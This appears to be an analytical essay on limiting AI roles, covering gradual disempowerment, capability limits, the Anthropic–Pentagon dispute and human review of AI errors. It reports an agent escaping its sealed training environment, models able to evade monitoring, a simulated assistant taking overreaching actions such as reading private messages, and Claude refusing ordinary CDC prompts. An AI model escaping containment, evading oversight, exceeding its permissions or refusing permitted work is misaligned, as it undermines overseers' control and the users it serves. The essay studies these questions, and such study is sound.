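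Delay is also more useful than the Mechanize essay suggests. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. But if engineers kept AI out of direct control of a power grid for ten years and used the time to learn how such systems fail, the limit would have served its purpose even if it then expired.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more broadly that the essay ignores the possibility of societies getting better at acting together. He grants that humanity coordinates badly now, but he sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless. This rebuts the claim that the outcome is already fixed, but it is no reason to think the first group will win.

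Predicting that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) observes that people who expect AI to transform society have a reason to try to get there first, which adds to the competitive pressure. The paper traces this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would lead to superhuman machines. It also distinguishes the claim that such a transformation is inevitable from the weaker claim that it is likely. The weaker claim is enough to trouble supporters of role limits, because strong commercial incentives could erode many limits even if the transformation is not inevitable.

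### Losing influence one role at a time

Kulveit rejects inevitability, but he does not think sensible limits on individual systems will be enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he, Raymond Douglas and others argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system obeys its instructions.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people in order to function. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over their work, a refusal matters less. People still vote, but politicians depend less on them. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others. For example, a company that makes its money without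 workers can spend some of it lobbying for looser rules, which let it replace more people.

A city council might use one AI system to rank housing applications, another to draft the budget, and another to summarise residents' complaints for councillors. Each system would have a fixed task and an official who could stop it, and the council could reopen any decision. An auditor who checked the systems one by one would approve them all. But the council would have lost influence over housing without anyone choosing that, because councillors would learn about housing from one system's summary and weigh it against another system's budget, and the clerks who might have noticed something wrong would have left.

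Small losses of human control add up. If each delegation to AI cut people's remaining share of an institution's decisions by 2%, few managers would object to any one of them, but after 50 delegations that share would fall to 36% (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). This calculation leaves out the way losses in one area spread to others, which Kulveit and his co-authors think makes the problem worse.

Reversibility has the same weakness. A hospital that automates its billing can return the work to people by hiring clerks from other hospitals, but no hospital can do this if they all automate in the same few years, because there will be no clerks to hire.

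Drago makes a similar argument by analogy with countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments often neglect their people because the money comes from elsewhere, and he fears that AI revenue would have the same effect. He quotes an earlier essay in which Barnett himself guessed that wages had roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Drago also quotes Mechanize's answer that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale, although many rich people would rather they did not. On this view, people could keep a good share of the wealth without earning wages.

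The example of pensioners partly supports the Mechanize view. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies their votes protect expensive pensions. However, they live among workers who expect to retire, and the government still needs those workers. Drago adds that oil states that treat their citizens well tend to be those where citizens could credibly challenge the government, and automated repression could remove that threat. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can keep political power once the economy no longer needs them, and no society has yet tested this for its whole population.

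*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms and historical parallels, and does not measure any loss of influence that AI has already caused. It supports some limits, including restrictions on AI autonomy in some areas and required human oversight of critical decisions. It mainly objects to judging each role separately. A regulator could respond by reserving whole classes of decisions for people, such as criminal sentencing or the command of police, or by tracking how many people in a sector can still do the work. Such rules would be harder to defend than a spending cap, because they would forbid many uses that are harmless on their own.

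### Systems that can leave their roles

A list of permissions restrains an AI system only if the system cannot get around it or does not try to. More capable systems are more likely to be able to get around it. Whether a system tries depends on its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. Critics who reason this way conclude that developers must limit capability or solve alignment for role limits to work.

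In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz raised a version of this objection against OpenAI. He read the company as assuming that AI can remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, with people directing it and staying in control. He did not see how this could work, and he expected many current trends in AI behaviour to reverse, perhaps suddenly, once systems became capable enough.

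OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

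Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This threshold would also protect monitored roles.

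A limit on capability faces the same commercial pressure as a limit on roles. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its sealed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. The pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts its competitive position, but the appeal for shared rules suggests that OpenAI does not expect to keep doing so alone.

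Capability limits have the practical advantage of needing fewer parties to agree and fewer sites to inspect, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while a vast number of organisations use them. But each of those companies has far more to gain by breaking the agreement than a firm has by dropping a check on refunds. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

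### Measuring capability

A shared limit also needs a shared measure. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. An evaluator gives the model a passage of N words or word fragments and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each one before seeing it. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N

perplexity = e^loss

where the sum runs over all N fragments. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better. To compare models fairly, developers would have to test them on the same text and correct for differences in how each model splits it up.

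OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week before and published the company's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks the measure is much better than computing power alone because developers have been learning to get more out of the same computing power.

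Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but objects to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well.

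According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. The report also lists GPT-4.5 with a lower loss than o3 but a score of 137, against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

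Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat very easily, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on the first stage of training would push them to put more effort into the second, where he sees a greater risk of models learning unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

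Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for role limits. A model with modest general scores that is good at hiding its actions could be more dangerous in a bank's payments department than a stronger model whose work people can follow.

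Kaplan's objections concern the measure, so the case for limiting capability still stands, but they make such a limit harder to put into practice. Limits on roles would still be needed, because a model well below any threshold could do great harm with access to a company's bank account. The best answer to the capability argument is that a system without a password must first get past the defences, which defenders can keep improving. This answer holds only while the defenders stay ahead, which is one reason supporters of role limits might want capability limits too.

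### Observations that would favour each side

The economic argument is easiest to test in work where agents are already cheaper than people with tools and the law allows either. If firms that restrict their agents' access and spending keep their customers for several years while agents improve, competition is probably weaker than the critics think. If those firms lose business to less careful rivals, or drop their limits as soon as a rival does, the critics are probably right. Drago's hopes also require that assisting tools improve fast enough to stay competitive and that ordinary people keep buying them.

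If a country gave up a quick and large economic or military advantage and held to that decision for decades, it would directly contradict Barnett and colleagues' argument. A lasting rule about how firms may use agents would be enough for supporters of role limits, but it would not contradict that argument, given what Barnett and colleagues concede about regulation.

Gradual disempowerment would show up in institutions rather than in individual AI systems. A strike that no longer disrupts anything would support Kulveit's argument, as would a government that raised more of its revenue from AI companies and then spent less on schools and health. If public spending held up while wages' share of national income fell, Mechanize's confidence in redistribution would look better founded.

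The capability argument depends on how AI systems get the access they use to do harm. Narrower roles would have prevented most of the damage if people usually granted that access, but much less if the systems usually obtained it themselves despite competent security. In the second case, the argument for limiting capability directly would be stronger.

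## The dispute over whether the vendor or the buyer sets the limits

A developer can limit how buyers use its model, and a buyer may not want those limits. In 2026, such a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached two federal courts. Anthropic wanted to keep its Claude models from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

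### Why a developer might refuse

A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January that the company's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. Similarly, an engine maker might refuse to supply a car engine for an aircraft, even if the customer was a good pilot.

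Anthropic's argument about surveillance relied less on Claude's failures. The company believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records about ordinary people but have too few staff to read them. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. The law would be the same but would protect people less in practice, so a promise to stay within it would be worth less.

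Refusing to take part in something is also different from preventing it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only deciding what it would sell, as any company may.

The reliability argument gives a developer a better claim to set limits than the surveillance argument does. Anthropic has tested Claude far more than most buyers could, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a free society should allow.

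### Why a government might insist on deciding

An elected government answers to voters, the legislature and the courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If surveillance law is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every supplier. A company's usage policy covers only its own customers, and the company can rewrite it without asking the public. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a vendor barred the government from using its model to investigate tax fraud or pollution.

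Armed forces also need to know that their tools will be available. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that takes the business and keeps a say in operations.

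One episode in the negotiations gives this objection some force. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with minutes to respond to an attack could not wait for a company's executives to discuss the request.

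Vendor limits can also block ordinary work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than one adapted for government. The agency needed Anthropic's help to resolve the refusals. Anthropic worked with the government on a fix, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

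The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If so, either side could have conceded and lost little, the Pentagon by accepting Anthropic's terms or Anthropic by relying on the law. But both acted as though the terms made a difference. The terms probably mattered most for uses that a government lawyer would approve and Anthropic would not, such as a large analysis of commercially available data that happened to include many Americans.

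### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security problem at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

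The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

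Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

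Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

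The disputed limit was weaker than either side's language suggested. The California court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. It also could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had deployed. It could only supply a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but the company had no technical means of exercising one.

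### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The California case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim of secret access and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

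Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. But she did not give Anthropic a right to set terms for the military, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

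The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington under a broader 2018 law. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchasing during a conflict.

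The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote off-switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

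The weakness in this reasoning is that every developer shapes its models through training. Anthropic differed in openly stating a restriction in a contract, and a saboteur would have little reason to announce its intentions. In her dissent, Judge Henderson read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law applies only to deceptive conduct. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

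The majority still had a reasonable concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Testing each new version gives the Pentagon some protection, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so a buyer has to trust the developer to some extent. That need for trust would justify switching to a supplier the Pentagon trusts more, but it is a weaker reason for the much wider ban on contractors that Hegseth had announced.

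The two rulings can coexist. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions under the narrower statute. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, whereas Judge Lin had found retaliation for speech. Both rulings allow a vendor to refuse a sale and the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but they differ on how far the government may go in penalising a vendor that refuses.

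On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open and the designation still in force.

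Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the company's Mythos model, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. On 27 October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, announced a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The deal is hard to reconcile with a serious fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, though it does not prove the designation wrong, because a civilian office can tolerate an unreliable supplier more easily than an army can.

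### The GSA's contract clause

In March, the GSA had proposed terms close to the Pentagon's position for its own AI contracts. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) linked the proposal to the Anthropic dispute, noting that the GSA had just removed Anthropic from its contract programmes.

Under the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would have received an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any vendor policy that conflicted with it. A usage policy that banned mass surveillance would therefore not have applied to lawful surveillance. *GSA's New AI Clause*,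 by the law firm Baker Botts, also concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies.

The draft did leave vendors two ways to keep some limits. An agency and a contractor could agree to keep a vendor's restriction by revising the licence for a particular order, and the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model.

The second exception was awkward in practice. A developer can train a model to refuse, or add a separate filter that blocks certain requests and answers. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) read the ban as restricting filters and other guardrails that work while the model runs. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that vendors cannot easily separate or disable safety mechanisms built in through training. The draft could therefore have been a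 poor way to fit a model to its role, because it could have removed filters, which a vendor can adjust for each customer, and left trained refusals, which are much harder to adjust.

The March draft also gave the buyer more means of control by requiring vendors to summarise the intermediate steps of any agent and to give officials a way to oversee the system and intervene. These provisions would help an agency keep AI in a monitored role, but the agency would decide how to use them.

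The GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described it as "pulling back" from the sweeping licence. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the agency said it had substantially revised the first draft in response to comments. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted the GSA to clarify the clause's scope and make compliance easier.

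The final clause took effect on 19 October. It covers AI that the government buys, but generally not tools that contractors use only internally. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, with some qualification.

A vendor's restriction therefore survives unless it conflicts with something else in the clause. In the March draft, a ban on surveillance conflicted with both the licence and the rule against refusals. If both provisions are gone, the ban has no obvious conflict and should survive. They probably are gone, because the June draft pulled back from the licence, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions neither provision in its detailed account of the final text. By contrast, the clause's data protections would probably override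 a vendor policy of training models on government data.

An agency could still contest this reading by arguing that a refusal breaches the final clause, which requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond to requests for factual information or analysis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the wording broadly and try to "force the hand of a vendor", though he saw much less room for this than in the first version.

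The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails. The GSA pulled back from the broad licence but kept the power to stop using a product, which can give the federal government leverage over vendors. The clause governs GSA contracts, while Hegseth's January order covers the Pentagon's own.

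### When rivals accept broader terms

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though as the head of a competing company he is not a neutral judge.

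A single firm's limit keeps AI out of a use only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If there are four such suppliers, each with an 80% chance of holding to the same limit, and they decide independently, the chance that all four hold is 41% (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). In practice, suppliers watch one another, so an industry standard would raise that chance, and seeing one firm punished for keeping its limit would probably lower it.

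Any one vendor's limits restrain the buyer less as rival models improve. Anthropic had some bargaining power because Claude was hard to replace. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", and Michael kept negotiating after the deadline. But a vendor would keep that power only while its models stayed ahead, and safety limits should hold even after it loses that lead.

The penalty also went far beyond the lost Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may become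 more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The trade association CCIA criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for increasing uncertainty among contractors.

In the refund model, a government could add a penalty to make a company keep human review, but in this dispute the government penalised a company for keeping a limit. If the appeals ruling stands, other vendors have reason to expect similar treatment, and a limit that depends on one firm's willingness to lose money becomes less reliable.

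Anthropic's stand brought the two uses into public debate and led the Pentagon to deny on the record that it wanted either. A later official who wanted to use AI for mass surveillance would have to explain that denial. But the denial is a spokesman's statement, which a future secretary could abandon more easily than a statute.

The GSA, by contrast, backed down within about three months, after many contractors objected. The comparison is imperfect, because less was at stake for civilian agencies and many contractors cared more about their intellectual property and compliance costs than about surveillance or weapons. But because much of the industry shared the complaint, the GSA could not avoid it by switching suppliers.

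## Whether human reviewers catch an AI system's errors

A vendor can drop its own restrictions, but a deployer can impose human review by itself, and a legislature can require it of everyone. Bank of Singapore relies on human review for its memos on clients' wealth, and the retail bank that Bosch and colleagues interviewed relies on it for all its AI. Whether review makes a role safer depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, and research on automation since the 1980s has given reasons to doubt that reviewers catch enough of them.

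### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example is the refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

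The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could have an employee click "confirm" on every result and then claim that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the score to lenders. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside Article 22. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It observed that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. Treating the score as mere preparation would have risked circumvention of the law, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will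 Reverberate Across Sectors*.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even when nobody invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). The ruling is sensible because it depends on what determines the outcome, not on who signs the letter. But "draws strongly" is hard to apply. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may be studying each file and usually agreeing with it. The rules may also change, since the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed a position in October 2026 on simplifying data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

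The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some biometric identification, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

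None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in preparing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The amended Act also exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a company installs in November 2027 could therefore never come under Article 14 if its design does not change significantly.

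Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, because a reviewer's workload and surroundings can cause the bias too. It also doubts that a duty of awareness is easy to enforce. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. But a provider could include a good warning about automation bias, and a deployer could appoint a qualified person, without either knowing how many errors that person catches.

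Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, had made a broader version of this complaint in 2022. He collected 41 policies on human oversight of these algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required that officials be able to override an algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable and by shifting blame from the agency that bought it to the employee overseeing it.

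Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before a public body approves the algorithm. His study reviewed policies and earlier research, most of it on simpler tools than today's agents, so it cannot show how well people supervise an agent in 2026. His demand for evidence is still sound, and Article 14 does not clearly meet it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

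*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article on industrial control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described why it is difficult for people to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. Operators lose practice too, so they may lack the skill to take over when the machine fails.

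A clerk reviewing the AI agent's work at the refund desk would rarely see a serious error. Suppose the agent makes one in every 2,000 refunds. If the clerk is paid $30 an hour and each review costs $2, the clerk has four minutes per refund and reviews 120 in an eight-hour day. A serious error would then come up about once every 17 working days. Between errors, the clerk gets the same results by approving everything as by checking carefully, and approving everything is much easier.

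Automation bias makes matters worse, because a reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. Trusting the system can be reasonable. If an agent has been right about 1,999 of 2,000 refunds, it will probably be right about the next one, and a clerk who doubts it will often be mistaken. Clerks may learn in training that the agent is fallible, but in their daily work they see that it is nearly always right.

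Time and information also limit what a reviewer can catch. If the company cuts the four minutes to 30 seconds, the clerk can confirm that the form is complete but probably can't read the customer's emails. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, more time won't help much, because a summary that leaves out the decisive email will still look consistent.

Software developers report similar difficulties in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. These developers were checking work in their own field, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation.

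### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task, and together the experiments gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

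Across the whole collection, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when that was the people, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The bird identifiers were apparently able to tell when to ignore the AI, while the people judging hotel reviews overruled it at the wrong times.

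This pattern is a problem for human review as a long-term safeguard, because models have improved a great deal since 2023. If it holds, adding a reviewer will lower average accuracy more often as AI overtakes reviewers at more tasks, and deployers will be paying for review that makes decisions worse overall.

But average accuracy doesn't fully measure how useful a safety reviewer is. In most of these experiments, missing a fake review counted the same as rejecting a genuine one. A refund clerk who delays 20 good refunds by a day and stops one $5,000 error has made 20 mistakes but saved the company money. A person can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still be worth having as a reviewer, if the person's mistakes do little harm and the person would notice the AI's worst errors. We can't tell from the meta-analysis how often that is true. It also covers people who used an AI's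 advice to make a decision, whereas people supervising agents must decide whether to let an action go ahead.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company warns of approval fatigue. The high rate could mean that some users approve anything.

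However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer approves the 930 good ones. A reviewer who refuses 7% at random without reading them also approves 930, but stops only about five of the 70 bad ones. Anthropic does not say how many requests a careful user would have refused, so its figure could come from either kind of reviewer, or from one in between.

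Whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors depends on how they respond to requests they ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this in an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

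One group had to approve or refuse every action, and spent about eight seconds on each. These participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so they were clearly paying attention, but they still let through too many overreaching actions to be good protection.

These two rates help interpret the Anthropic figure. If 2% of an agent's requests were overreaching, people who behaved like this group would approve about 93% of all requests (0.98 × 94.1% + 0.02 × 40.3% ≈ 93%) while stopping about 60% of the overreaching ones. Real users may do worse, because more than a third of the actions in the experiment were overreaching, and people tend to look less carefully for things they rarely find.

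Yan's definition of overreach also affects how bad the results look. In the group that judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the assigned task but which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was away. Some approvals probably reflect what people wanted. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake.

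Another group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. This group blocked 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then mostly said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the time.

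Participants reported feeling about equally in control whichever method they used. A firm that surveys its reviewers to check whether review works could therefore get reassuring answers from people who let most of the overreach through. Yan later added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, so the exact gap between the groups is less certain than the two failures of judgment within them.

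### Whether more requests make people less careful

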